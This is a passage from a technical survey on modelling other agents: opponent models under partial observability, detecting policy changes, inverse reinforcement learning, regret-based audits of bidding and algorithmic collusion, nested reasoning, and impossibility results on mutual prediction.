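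A modeller without a simulator has fewer training targets to choose from. Training a network to predict the opponent's observations requires a record of what the opponent saw, which an adversary won't share. The patrol analysts can see whether a drone came and always know their own losses, so they can train a network to predict either one, whatever the patrol's owner conceals.

### Seeing only one's own side

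The early designs assumed that the modeller could watch everything the other agent did. *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht, 2021) introduced LIAM, a method that drops this assumption. Its encoder reads only the modeller's own observations and actions. During training, its decoder learns to reconstruct the other agent's observations and actions, which the researchers record. They discard the decoder after training.

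LIAM was trained and tested against ten fixed policies in each of three small games. In all three, it scored closer to a version with full access to the other agent's observations and actions than to one with no model of that agent. In one game, each agent has to reach the landmark that matches its own colour, but only its partner can see that colour. After ten steps, LIAM identified its own colour correctly more than 90% of the time by watching how the partner reacted to its messages. LIAM requires the other agent's actions to affect what the modeller observes. Otherwise, its vector representing the other agent can only describe an average over the pool of policies.

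A company defending its computers against an intruder has the same restricted view. Ordinary staff set off alerts too, and an administrator's health check can look exactly like an intruder's scan. *FOE-Dreamer* (Du and Kiekintveld, 2026) uses a network of eight machines running real software, with simulated staff and two scripted attackers. The "Avoidant" attacker leaves a machine at the first sign of a decoy, while the "Enticed" one carries on if the potential reward is high enough. Every five seconds, the defender could isolate or reboot a machine, watch it more closely, plant a decoy or do nothing. The defender's encoder read only the defender's own telemetry and recent actions. The attacker's true actions and targets were used as labels to train the decoder, never as inputs.

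After three days of training, the defender's average loss per episode, which counts the attacker's progress and the disruption to staff, was 48 against Avoidant and 38 against Enticed. Losses were about twice as high with two standard reinforcement learning methods. When Du and Kiekintveld removed the component that separates staff activity from the effects of the defender's own actions, the losses rose to 62 and 48. Removing the opponent model as well raised them to 78 and 58. They didn't try removing the opponent model alone, so its contribution to the complete system is unknown.

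The training answers would be hard to get for a real intruder. Du and Kiekintveld had them because they wrote the attackers themselves. Their defender learned to cope with two attackers it had practised against, but they did not show that it could handle new attackers or ones that learn. It also met the limit that Papoudakis and colleagues describe. When the intruder rewrote a script that the system runs on a schedule, no alert appeared until the next scheduled run, so the defender had no evidence of the change before then.

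### When the model improves play

*When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?* (Petran and Edelkamp, 2027) tests its title question with two agents that compete for food on an 11-by-11 grid and see only the squares within two steps (thick fog) or five (thin fog). The opponent model takes up to 50 past observations and produces a heatmap of where the opponent is probably heading. Petran and Edelkamp labeled the training data from finished games, treating each place where the opponent ate as its goal during the preceding moves. They had to train the heatmap on recorded games first, because otherwise the network that chose the moves learned to ignore the early, meaningless heatmaps and rarely started using them again.

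Petran and Edelkamp trained the agent, and a comparison agent with no heatmap, against a "greedy" opponent that goes for the nearest food. They tested both against that opponent and two others. One picks a food item at random and sticks to it. The other, the stalker, sees through the fog and races to the food nearest the learner. The table shows the agent's lead over the comparison agent in goals per game. The map has seven items of food, so an even split is 3.5. The "blanked" columns show the lead when the heatmap was erased during the test.

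| Opponent | Thick fog | Thick fog, blanked | Thin fog | Thin fog, blanked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | +0.64 | −0.47 | +0.41 | −0.07 |
| Random choice | +0.31 | −0.37 | +0.52 | +0.28 |
| Stalker | +0.12 | −0.26 | +0.02 | −0.10 |

The model helped against opponents that were after food, because the fog hid their goals. It helped little against the stalker, whose goal depends on the learner's position, which the learner already knows. On a second map with the food close together, the lead over the comparison agent was at most 0.23 goals wherever that agent had trained successfully, since losing one race matters little when the next item is nearby.

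Some of the benefit did not come from prediction. With a less forgiving training method, the comparison agent's training often went badly and sometimes collapsed, while the agent with the opponent model never collapsed. Much of its lead in those runs remained when the heatmap was blanked, so the model seems to have helped by making training steadier. A much simpler aid also closed part of the gap. When both agents kept a running map of where they believed the food and the opponent were, the average lead of the agent with the opponent model against the greedy opponent in thin fog fell from 0.96 goals to 0.04. In thick fog its lead was still 0.60 goals.

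The study used only three training runs per setting, and some of the leads in the table are smaller than the variation between runs. Blanking the heatmap also gives the network a kind of input that was absent from its training, which may itself lower its performance. Still, the results suggest that a modeller could start with an easy check, comparing the opponent model with a simple running estimate before committing to the full design.

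### Noticing that the policy has changed

The counterpart's weights may change during play, while the modeller's stay fixed. If the owner replaces the counterpart's program, the modeller usually sees a run of bad forecasts. Suppose the model predicts that the patrol will answer one incursion in ten. A forecast of "no answer" is then wrong 10% of the time, but this rises to 90% if the owner installs a program that answers nine in ten. DriftER, a method covered in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017), learns a model of the opponent, tracks how well it predicts and flags a switch when its predictions get worse. It assumes that the opponent stays the same for long enough to learn the model. *Adaptive Opponent Policy Detection in Multi-Agent MDPs* (2024) describes a lighter approach that keeps a running estimate of the error without storing past observations, and moves to the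 most probable alternative policy after a switch.

Forecast errors alone can miss a change. Suppose the patrol answers half of all incursions at random, so a yes-or-no forecast is right half the time. If half the forecasts are "yes", they will still be right half the time after the owner raises the rate to 0.9. The analysts need to compare the model with a specific alternative. Page's CUSUM test, a classical method, does this with a running score. To detect a rise from 0.5 to about 0.9, the analysts can add 1 for each answer and subtract 3 for each silence, never letting the score fall below zero, and raise an alarm when it reaches a threshold. The points are roughly proportional to the logarithm of how much more probable each result is under the new rate than under the old. The table gives average numbers of incursions.

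| Alarm threshold | Between false alarms, rate still 0.5 | To detect a rise to 0.9 | To detect a rise to 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 60 | 7 | 29 |
| 10 | 1,418 | 15 | 252 |

Doubling the threshold roughly doubles the delay in detecting a large change and makes false alarms more than twenty times rarer. For a small change, it adds a very long delay. The score also does not detect any fall in the rate, so the analysts need a second score for falls.

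Experiments with noisier data show the same trade-off. Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026), in *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, monitored the rewards of two cooperating agents and changed the reward rule at episode 20,000. A detector run on lightly smoothed rewards detected the change after about 104 episodes, but it had already raised about 298 false alarms. The same detector run on raw rewards raised no false alarms, but it missed the change in two of three runs and took more than 18,000 episodes to detect it in the other. Their own method, which adds a step that picks out sudden jumps, took about 251 episodes and raised about 11 false alarms. The experiment changed the task, not an opponent, and had only three runs. Monitoring one's own rewards is easy because it needs no opponent model, but it only detects changes that have already affected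 those rewards.

After an alarm, the modeller has to decide how much of the old record to discard. *DARLING* (2026) describes an algorithm that restarts learning whenever its detector flags a change, and sets aside regular rounds for probing so that it can detect the next one. A sliding window, such as the window of recent games that Jing and colleagues use, needs no alarm because old data drop out automatically. If the analysts estimate an answer rate near 0.5 from the last 20 incursions, the typical error is about 0.11. Using the last 100 reduces the error to 0.05, but the old policy then affects the estimate for 100 incursions after the owner has replaced it. Old models can still be worth keeping, since an opponent may go back to an earlier strategy, and recognising that strategy is quicker than learning it again.

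*Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) points out that no detector relying on passive observation can reveal a switch between systems that behave identically under one's current play. The Copier and the Avenger, for example, behave identically while the firm posts High.

Even when a modeller notices a change, better forecasts may not bring higher payoffs. *Epistemic Social Learning* (2026) tested several methods on twelve games with three actions per player, against opponents that switched behaviour every 200 rounds and occasionally in between. In the 100 rounds after a switch, a method that tracked switches among a fixed set of behaviours made the best forecasts, but a method that learned new behaviours as it played lost the least payoff. A modeller should measure forecasts and payoffs separately, as Xie and colleagues do, along with choices and wins.

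### Unfamiliar counterparts

A network trained to predict a pool of agents learns a prior from that pool, but an adversary may not come from it. When Rabinowitz and colleagues tested a network on agents from a different population, it predicted them less accurately than a network trained on that population. A network trained only on agents that strongly favour one move gives "left" a probability of about 0.96 after an agent plays it once, even if that agent is choosing almost at random.

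Tests on new opponents are often easier than they sound. The 120 new agents in the maze experiment had the same three designs and goals as the training agents, and differed only in the random numbers used in training. Petran and Edelkamp's random-choice opponent was new to the network that chose the moves, but it had appeared in the recorded games that trained the heatmap. In the poker test in *Generalized Intention Modeling*, the new opponents came from the same six regions of the strategy space as the training opponents. Within each region one counter-strategy beats every opponent, so an agent that had learned all six already had the right one for each new opponent. In the chase and food-gathering games, where the new opponents came from separate training runs, scores generally fell for every method.

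*Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) reports that two pricing programs trained separately and then paired without further learning can earn less than they would under ordinary competition. Each had learned its responses against a different partner.

The problem is worse with an adversary, because its owner can choose its policy with the modeller in mind. Average accuracy weights each policy by its share of the pool, so a policy that is rare or missing there has little or no effect on the figure. The attack on KataGo used such a policy, which relied on positions that strong players seldom create. A trained network also gives no warning when an input is unfamiliar, and produces a vector and a confident forecast regardless. The running check on forecast errors can supply that warning if the modeller has worked out beforehand how large the errors normally are.

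Testing the network on whole families left out of training is more informative. An analyst who held back random games from each of OpenAI's small models would have found that the network predicted all of them well. Holding back all of GPT-5 Mini's games instead would have shown how badly a network trained on the far more cooperative GPT-4o Mini predicts it. That error is a better guide to what will happen when an adversary's owner installs a new model.

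## Inferring the counterpart's goals

Inferring the counterpart's goal could help forecast its behaviour in unfamiliar situations, where a trained model is unreliable. The goal may also stay the same when the program is replaced. An advertiser that replaces its bidding software still earns the same amount from each customer, so an estimate of that amount stays useful after the old bids become irrelevant. Both advantages depend on the system pursuing the inferred goal.

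### Working backwards from actions to rewards

Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) sets out the problem of finding reward functions that would make an observed policy the best one. Ordinary reinforcement learning instead starts from a reward function, which gives each situation a number, and looks for the policy that collects the most reward. Ng and Russell wanted to find the reward function because they thought it "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*).

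Suppose there are finitely many situations, and label the actions so that the one the policy takes in each situation is a₁. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

$$(P_{a_1}-P_a)(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R \succeq 0.$$

R lists the reward of each situation, and P_a gives the probabilities of moving from each situation to each other one under action a. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. $(I-\gamma P_{a_1})^{-1}R$ is the total reward the agent can expect from each situation if it keeps to its policy. So under this condition, no other action leads, on average, to more valuable situations than the chosen action does.

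Many reward functions make the observed policy optimal. One that is zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy equally good. Ng and Russell called this problem degeneracy, and it matters most when the situation changes.

Suppose the patrol system has sent a drone to every boat so far, and every boat has passed close to an oil platform in clear weather. Each flight lowers the owner's payoff by 1. If the owner's goal is Guard, the owner wants to protect the platform and expects to lose 5 if the system sends no drone to a boat near it. If the goal is Photograph, the owner gains 3 from a picture of any boat and does not care about the platform. The table gives the owner's payoff from sending a drone and from doing nothing.

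| Situation | Guard: send / do nothing | Photograph: send / do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Near the platform, clear weather | −1 / −5 | 2 / 0 |
| Far from the platform, clear weather | −1 / 0 | 2 / 0 |
| Near the platform, thick fog | −1 / −5 | −1 / 0 |

Under either goal, the counterpart would send a drone every time in the recorded situation, so the record is not enough to tell which goal it has. A boat far from the platform would get a drone only under Photograph, and a boat near it in thick fog would get one only under Guard.

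Ng and Russell's method favours candidate rewards that are small and leave a wide gap between the best action and the next best. With these numbers, the gap is 4 under Guard and 2 under Photograph. A wide gap makes a reward convenient to work with, but it gives no reason to think that the owner holds that reward.

Ambiguity about the reward is harmless for some purposes. In *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng (2004) showed that a learner can perform almost as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward, without recovering that reward. This is enough for a robot that copies a skilled driver, but it does not help the analysts forecast the adversary's response to the first boat off the usual route.

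The method also assumes that the observed policy is optimal. Ng and Russell named imperfect behaviour as an important problem for later work, and researchers studying online auctions have since found a weaker assumption to replace optimality.

### What an advertiser's bids reveal

Search engines auction the ad space beside their results. An advertiser bids an amount per click and, for each click it receives, pays the lowest bid that would have kept its position. The value of a click to the advertiser is private. Economists had usually inferred it by assuming that the bidders were in equilibrium. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) considered this assumption unrealistic in a market where advertisers constantly add and drop ads and adjust their bids by software.

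They assumed only that the advertiser has low regret. Regret is how much more it would have earned, on average, by keeping to the best single bid throughout, with everyone else's bids unchanged. If v is the value of a click and ε is the regret, then for every fixed bid b′

$$v\,\Delta P(b') \le \Delta C(b') + \varepsilon.$$

The auction data are enough to compute ΔP(b′), the change in the advertiser's average number of clicks per auction if it had always bid b′, and ΔC(b′), the corresponding change in its average payment.

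Suppose an advertiser got 100 clicks for $100 over 1,000 auctions. A higher fixed bid would have brought 120 clicks for $140. If the advertiser has no regret, the 20 extra clicks were worth at most $40 to it, or $2.00 each. A lower fixed bid would have brought 80 clicks for $70, so the 20 clicks it would have lost were worth at least the $30 it would have saved, or $1.50 each. Allowing a regret of up to $10 over the 1,000 auctions widens the range to between $1.00 and $2.50 per click. Nekipelov and colleagues call the set of all pairs of value and regret that fit the bids the rationalizable set.

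Sometimes no value is consistent with zero regret. If the higher bid would have brought its 20 extra clicks for only $20, a click would have to be worth at most $1.00 and at least $1.50. The smallest regret that removes the contradiction is $5 per 1,000 auctions, which implies a value of $1.25. The value that needs the least regret is a common estimate, and *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) finds it by trying every whole number from 1 to 60. According to *Learning and Trust in Auction Markets* (2017), the shape of the set also depends on the learning algorithm's settings, so it can help identify both the algorithm and the value.

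Nekipelov and colleagues applied the method to a week of data from nine accounts on Microsoft's Bing that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. They measured each listing's regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. In each account, almost 30% of listings had essentially no regret. The rest were spread roughly evenly between 0 and 0.4, so some earned only about 60% as much as the best fixed bid would have. Average bids were about 60% of the inferred values.

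*Econometrics for Learning Agents* interprets the high-regret listings in its Bing data as ones where the bidding software was still learning. The low-regret listings are harder to interpret, because a bid that never changes can also have low regret. As long as each extra click costs more than the last, any constant bid is the best fixed bid for some value per click, even if someone picked it at random. Only the advertisers knew their true values, so the Bing data cannot show whether the paper's estimates of them were right.

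Other studies give the approach some support. *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms* (Hartline, 2026) reviews work by Noam Nisan and Gali Noti, who found that regret-based predictions beat classical models on several datasets from experiments with people. In later work on online ad auctions, Noti and Vasilis Syrgkanis predicted behaviour better than classical methods did when conditions such as the supply of advertising space changed. A modeller would want to know the counterpart's goal to make this kind of forecast.

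### Auditing a seller's prices

A regulator can ask a similar question about a seller that sets prices by algorithm, with an unknown cost in place of the unknown value. Jason Hartline, Sheng Long and Chenhao Zhang proposed such an audit in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), using a stricter measure called calibrated regret or swap regret. Ordinary regret compares what the seller earned over the whole record with what it would have earned at one fixed price. Calibrated regret also counts what the seller could have gained by changing only some of its prices, for instance by posting $9 every time it had posted $10.

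Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, showed why the stricter measure, calibrated regret, is needed. One seller can steer a rival that uses a common type of learning algorithm into high prices for much of the game while both keep low ordinary regret. If both sellers have low calibrated regret, they end up with competitive prices, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains.

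With enough data, the audit almost always passes a seller whose regret is below a chosen threshold and fails one whose regret is more than twice that. Each halving of the threshold takes about four times as many rounds. The seller also has to record the probability with which its algorithm chose each price, because nobody observes how much it would have sold at other prices. An outsider might estimate those probabilities from prices posted close together in time, but only if the algorithm changes slowly.

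The auditor can mistake high prices for a sign of high costs. Hartline and colleagues simulated two sellers with costs of 0.1 and 0.2, for whom the highest competitive prices were 0.50 and 0.55. Both used Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of the payoff from each action. In most runs they settled at 0.60 and 0.65. The first seller's regret was about 0.012 at its true cost, so it would fail an audit with a threshold of 0.006. But if the auditor accepts that the cost might be 0.3, the regret at that cost is about 0.003 and the seller passes. A competitive seller with a cost of 0.3 and an overcharging seller with a cost of 0.1 have similar records, although in a price war the competitive seller would lose money on every sale below 0.30.

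A failed audit does not show that the seller meant to collude. In the simulation, neither program looked for a way to keep prices high. Each wrongly assumed that the payoff from a price was stable, when its rival was learning too. Hartline adds that nobody can distinguish a seller who posts a high price to lead others to raise theirs from one who does so out of ignorance.

The audit also judges only one run of an algorithm. Hartline and colleagues proved that no method can reliably judge the algorithm itself from a single record. For example, a program could secretly select a competitive algorithm or an overcharging one at random before its first move and use it from then on. Its prices would reveal only the algorithm it had selected.

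### Whose profit the software pursues

*Shared Bidding Algorithms and Competition* (Eschenbaum, 2026) applies a related method to commercial software that bids for large batteries in Australia's national electricity market. These batteries store power when it is cheap and sell it when it is expensive. Two programs, Tesla Autobidder and Fluence Mosaic, run two-thirds of the battery capacity whose software provider is known, often for competing owners.

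Some batteries held back power during the evening peak by offering it above the market price. Enough of the bids and market rules are public that Eschenbaum could rerun the market with a lower offer and calculate what each battery would have earned. When the owner would have gained from the lower offer, the owner's own profit cannot explain the actual bid. Eschenbaum used the bids to estimate how much weight each owner's bidding gave to the profits of other owners with the same software, where 0 means none and 1 means as much as the owner's own.

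The weight was close to 1 when the provider controlled between about 30% and 70% of the battery capacity bidding near the market price. Hidden costs would have had to be implausibly large to explain the bids. The effect appeared in bids submitted within fifteen minutes of delivery, when forecasts were accurate, and vanished in those submitted more than an hour ahead. Eschenbaum also formed 500 comparison groups of batteries with different providers, and none explained the bids as well as the real groups. The estimated cost to consumers was about $5.5 million a year.

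This is much stronger evidence than a simulation, and it shows that an outsider can learn whom a program's bids benefit without seeing its code. It is less clear whether the weight is a goal. Software built to maximise its customers' joint profit would presumably do so at any share, but the test found no such behaviour below a 30% share, although it could have detected it there. The estimate may describe only how the software bids under certain conditions.

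### When habit explains more than a goal

Two Q-learning programs that train against each other in a simulated market often reach prices well above the competitive level. The usual explanation, which resembles a goal, is that each program keeps its price high, punishes the other for undercutting, and then returns to the high price. In *Auditing Algorithmic Collusion from Strategy Graphs*, Eschenbaum and Meylahn (2026) trained 500 such pairs and scored their profits on a scale from 0 (competition) to 1 (monopoly). The average score was 0.65, but it fell to 0.14 when they matched programs from different pairs with no further learning.

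A general strategy of cooperating and punishing should have worked at least partly with a new partner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) reports five audits of such programs, none of which found a punishment mechanism. The high prices were specific to the pair that had trained together, and neither program had a strategy that was useful outside that pair. This is unsurprising because, although a Q-learning program has an entry for every situation, the entries for situations it seldom met in training can be almost arbitrary.

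How far this applies to real sellers is uncertain. The survey *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) found little evidence that Q-learning is widespread in commercial pricing.

A modeller can look for habits by splitting the record. Suppose a program always bids $1.00 for a click. In a quiet week, the last few clicks it wins add about $1.20 each to its total cost, and in a busy week they add about $2.00 each. Regret-based inference then puts the value of a click at about $1.20 in the quiet week and $2.00 in the busy one. If the advertiser's business has not changed, no single goal explains both estimates. A test on the two weeks together would find no regret, because $1.00 is the best fixed bid for some value in between.

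The same case shows when direct prediction does better. A modeller who inferred a value of $1.20 from the quiet week would wrongly expect the program to bid less in the busy one, while a modeller who had noted that it always bids $1.00 would be right. Regret that stays high is another warning, because a program that is still learning should reduce its regret over the weeks, whereas a bad habit keeps it high. The most direct check is to hold back whole conditions, as with the families of policies left out of training, and compare how well the two kinds of model forecast them.

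A third option is to simulate the counterpart's algorithm, if the modeller knows what kind it is. *Algorithmic Collusion is Algorithm Orchestration* (2025) describes a way to test whether observed prices fit particular Q-learning settings, by comparing their distribution with prices from simulated Q-learners. But an outsider seldom knows that the counterpart uses Q-learning at all.

Inferring goals also requires knowing what the alternatives would have yielded. Microsoft could calculate that for every bid because it ran the auctions, but a rival advertiser would have had to guess. The patrol analysts know even less, since they can only estimate what a flight costs the other side or what a photograph is worth. They can still use goals to decide which policies to consider, listing Guard and Photograph as types beside a simple habit, such as answering every boat on the usual route and ignoring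 all others. A drone meeting a boat far from the platform in clear weather would then be evidence for Photograph, and a drone meeting a boat near the platform in fog would be evidence against it. Neither observation would separate Guard from the habit. For that, the analysts would need to see the response to a boat that came close to the platform by another route.

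## When the counterpart is also predicting you

The analysts have been treating the patrol as a system that reacts to boats. Suppose the patrol's owner installs a program that forecasts where the next boat will cross. The boats' past crossings then become evidence for the other side, and any pattern the analysts find in the patrol may vanish soon after they start using it, because the program adjusts to what the boats do.

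### Levels of reasoning

A boat can cross by a northern or a southern channel, and the patrol must send its one drone to a channel before it knows the boat's choice. The boat wants to avoid the drone, and the patrol wants the drone to meet the boat. Out of habit, boats and the drone each take the northern channel seven times in ten. A level-0 player follows its habit without thinking about the other side. A level-1 player assumes that the other side is at level 0 and plays the best response, a level-2 player assumes that the other side is at level 1 and does the same, and so on.

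| Level | Boat takes | Drone covers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | north, 7 in 10 | north, 7 in 10 |
| 1 | south | north |
| 2 | south | south |
| 3 | north | south |
| 4 | north | north |
| 5 | south | north |

From level 1 onwards, each extra level reverses only one side's choice, and level 5 plays the same as level 1. The boat does best when it is exactly one level above the drone. Thinking further ahead can hurt, because a level-3 boat runs into a level-1 drone in the northern channel.

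The analysts can treat levels as types and update on them as before. Suppose they put the drone at level 0, 1 or 2 with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. The chance that it covers the north is then 0.61, so the boat should go south. If the drone turns up in the south, that rules out level 1 and raises the probability of level 2 to 0.77, so the next boat should go north. This works only while the drone stays at one level. If it also updates on the boats' choices, the analysts have to model how it learns too.

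*Interactive POMDP Lite* (2013) uses a more flexible scheme, in which a player spreads its belief over all the levels below its own. Its lowest level is also simpler, because the player there assumes that the other side acts at random. In either scheme, a player has to work out the lower levels before it can choose its own action.

### Beliefs about beliefs

In the channel game, only the other side's choice is hidden. In a real strait, the analysts may also not know where the drone is, how much fuel it has or whether it has spotted the boat. The standard model of planning under that kind of uncertainty is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. The agent keeps a probability for every possible state of the world, updates the probabilities after each observation, and picks actions for their long-run payoff.

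In 2005 Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi extended the model to situations with other agents, in *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings*. Their interactive POMDP replaces the state of the world with an interactive state, which pairs a physical state with a model of the other agent:

$$IS_{i,0} = S, \qquad IS_{i,l} = S \times M_{j,l-1}.$$

S is the set of physical states, and M_{j,l−1} is the set of models of agent j one level shallower than agent i's own reasoning. At level 0, the analysts have beliefs only about physical facts, such as the drone's position. At level 1, they also have beliefs about what the patrol believes, for example that it thinks the boat is still in harbour. At level 2, they have beliefs about what the patrol thinks the analysts believe.

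A model of the other agent doesn't have to attribute beliefs to it. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (2014) gives the example of a finite-state controller, a small program that switches between a few fixed modes. The analysts can therefore use one framework to weigh whether the patrol is following a simple habit or reasoning. The framework assumes that actions change only the physical world, so the analysts can influence the patrol's beliefs only through what they let it observe.

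Without a cut-off, the nesting of beliefs about each other's beliefs would go on forever, and no computer could carry out the reasoning. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi stop at a fixed level and accept that the agent is only "boundedly optimal". Such an agent has no accurate model of a counterpart that reasons at least as deeply as it does.

Even a few levels of nested modelling take a lot of computation. To forecast what the patrol will do under one model, the analysts have to solve the patrol's planning problem. If every agent considers ten possible models of the other, a level-1 analyst has 10 planning problems to solve, a level-2 analyst has 110 and a level-3 analyst has 1,110, because each model of the patrol contains ten models of the analysts, and so on down. Each problem also grows quickly with the number of moves ahead. Researchers reduce the computation by approximating. *Monte Carlo Sampling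 Methods* replaces full beliefs with random samples, and *Neural Amortized Inference for Nested Multi-agent Reasoning* (2023) trains neural networks to do some of the inference in advance.

### Why good predictors can fail to predict each other

Foster and Young (2001) proved in *On the Impossibility of Predicting the Behavior of Rational Agents* that perfectly rational players can fail to learn to predict each other whatever learning method they use, so faster computers would not remove the whole difficulty.

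Their example is matching pennies, which has the same structure as the channel game. Two players, A and B, each turn a penny to heads or tails at the same time. A wins if the pennies match, and B wins if they differ. If the winner gets a dollar, the only equilibrium is for each to play heads half the time. Each player can then know the other's probabilities exactly, even though nobody can predict a particular play.

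Foster and Young replace the dollar with snacks. B buys A an ice cream cone if both pennies show heads and a milkshake if both show tails. A buys B a coke if only A shows heads and a bag of chips if only B does. Neither knows how much the other likes each snack.

Suppose the record so far suggests that B will play tails next. If A trusts that forecast, A will certainly play tails to match. But if B also predicts well, B will expect this and play heads, which makes A's forecast wrong. Any forecast that gives one side a clearly best action has the same problem. For both players to predict well, at least one must randomise its next move, and the other must know the probabilities.

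A rational player randomises only if both options are equally good for it. Suppose B values the chips at 1.00 and the coke at 0.97, and loses 1.01 by buying a cone and 1.02 by buying a shake. B is then indifferent only if it forecasts that A will play heads with probability exactly 0.505. If the forecast is 0.506, B always plays tails, and if it is 0.504, B always plays heads.

There is no reason for the forecast to equal that exact number. B's forecast of A depends on the public record and on B's initial beliefs. It cannot depend on B's own tastes, because A does not know them and so cannot act on them. After ten rounds there are about a million possible records, so B has at most about that many possible forecasts. If B's tastes are drawn at random from a continuous range, the chance that they exactly fit one of those forecasts is zero. The same is true in every later round, so in each round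 at least one player makes a bad forecast.

The economist James Jordan had already used this argument in 1993 for players who care only about the current round. Foster and Young extended it to players who plan ahead. That took much more work, because patient players can use threats and promises, which might be predictable without randomising.

Foster and Young's theorem covers two-player zero-sum games in which every equilibrium gives each action some probability. A small random amount is added to each payoff once, before play begins, and each player sees only its own payoffs. A player learns to predict if the average squared error of its next-round forecasts falls to zero, which allows occasional mistakes. If the random amounts are small enough, then whatever the players' initial beliefs, with probability one at least one player never learns to predict and play never settles close to an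 equilibrium. For other finite games, with normally distributed random amounts, Foster and Young prove only that failure has some positive probability, which could be very small.

Foster and Young point out that the players' average behaviour can still be quite regular under the theorem. If both players in matching pennies use fictitious play, and so respond to the frequencies of each other's past moves, the long-run share of heads approaches the equilibrium share. A regulator watching two trading programs could therefore describe their average behaviour accurately while each program keeps misjudging the other's next move.

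The theorem also leaves open which player fails to predict the other. A modeller might predict well against a counterpart that predicts badly or doesn't predict at all. The theorem assumes strict rationality, under which a difference of 0.001 in a forecast is enough to turn a coin toss into a certain choice. Many learned systems instead sample their actions from a set of probabilities, and a tiny difference in value usually shifts those probabilities only slightly. This makes them easier to forecast than the players in the theorem, though they play slightly worse. Finally, the players in the theorem learn only from each other's actions, so it doesn't cover programs that can read each other's code.

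### The trouble with preparing for every opponent

Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, found that predicting well can conflict with playing well even when both players know all the payoffs.

He first shows that no forecasting rule can learn every opponent. For any rule that forecasts whether the drone will go north or south, there could be a drone that goes north whenever the rule gives north a probability of one half or less, and south otherwise. The forecast is then wrong by at least a half every time, however long the record gets. A modeller can therefore hope to predict only opponents from some limited set, and needs a reason to think the actual opponent belongs to it.

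A natural choice is the set of reasonably simple strategies, such as all programs up to a certain length. Nachbar requires such a set to be neutral, meaning that it isn't tailored to the payoffs, treats the two players alike, and includes trivial variants of its members, such as the same program with north and south swapped. If it includes strategies that randomise, it must also include some that don't. He proves that for any neutral set in matching pennies, rock-paper-scissors and many other games, either some player cannot learn to predict every strategy in the other's set, or some player has no best response in its own.

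The channel game shows why. For any fixed program that chooses the boat's channel, some other program sends the drone to meet the boat every time, and a neutral set that contains the first will also contain one like the second. If the boat's program is the best response to its owner's beliefs, the owner must be almost certain that the patrol isn't using the program that beats it, and so cannot learn to predict that program if the patrol does use it.

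If each side prepares only for programs under a certain length, its best response has to forecast all of those programs, and the code that does this makes the response longer than the limit. Each side's program is then one the other side did not prepare for. Nachbar claims only that caution in choosing beliefs does not guarantee successful prediction, not that prediction will usually fail in practice.

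In other games, some small sets of strategies do avoid the conflict. One such set, in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, contains every strategy of the form "cooperate until round t, or until the other player defects, and then defect for good". Whatever a player believes about which of these strategies it faces, its best response is also in the set. But Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, note that adding tit-for-tat, the Copier's rule from the pricing game, breaks this property.

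### Reflective oracles

Leike and colleagues wanted a large set of policies that contains the best responses to beliefs about policies in that set. This would give every player the grain of truth that Kalai and Lehrer's theorem requires. Their set includes every policy that a computer can run, and it depends on a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle. Any program can query the oracle about whether some program, possibly itself, will output 1 with a probability above a given number.

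Letting a program ask an oracle about its own output normally leads to paradox. The program could ask whether its probability of outputting 1 is above one half, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. A reflective oracle avoids the contradiction because it may answer at random when the true probability equals the number in the question. Here it answers yes half the time, so the program outputs 1 half the time, and the oracle's answers are consistent with the program's behaviour.

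*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2024) uses the same device to prove that Bayesian players in a known repeated game end up close to an equilibrium. In matching pennies, players who care mostly about the current round come to play heads about half the time, even though they aren't told to randomise.

The result doesn't contradict the earlier ones because it drops some of their assumptions. Nachbar's proof requires every randomising strategy in the set to have a similar one that never randomises, but some randomising strategies in the oracle's set have no such counterpart. Foster and Young's proof requires that payoffs can be any real number, but the oracle's set allows only countably many payoffs. Wyeth and colleagues add that the oracle's random answers influence the players' beliefs enough to make two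 actions exactly equal in value. Such ties almost never happen in Foster and Young's game.

However, no computer can run a reflective oracle exactly. Leike and colleagues prove that at least one such oracle is limit-computable, meaning that a program can print a series of guesses that converge on the oracle's answers, but nobody can tell how close the current guess is. All the players must also consult the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues call this assumption critical and find it hard to justify in the real world, although they suggest that it might suit members of a common culture. It is much less plausible for two rival states with separately trained systems.

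The players must also know what game they are in. Leike and colleagues describe two agents who play matching pennies without knowing the game. One repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two-thirds of the time, while the other always plays heads and wins the rest. Either could win every round by changing its play, but neither tries because each starts out nearly certain that leaving its routine would bring zero reward forever. If the agents instead use Thompson sampling, each drawing one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acting on it for a while, they explore enough to discover such mistakes and approach an equilibrium.

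### Modelling how the counterpart learns

A counterpart that learns from the modeller's behaviour can be steered as well as predicted. In the pricing game, suppose the firm's rival posts High with probability q each week and adjusts q by trial and error, raising it if that seems to earn more. If the rival posted High last week, the firm posts High with probability m, so m measures how reliably the firm rewards a High. If the rival posted Low, the firm posts Low.

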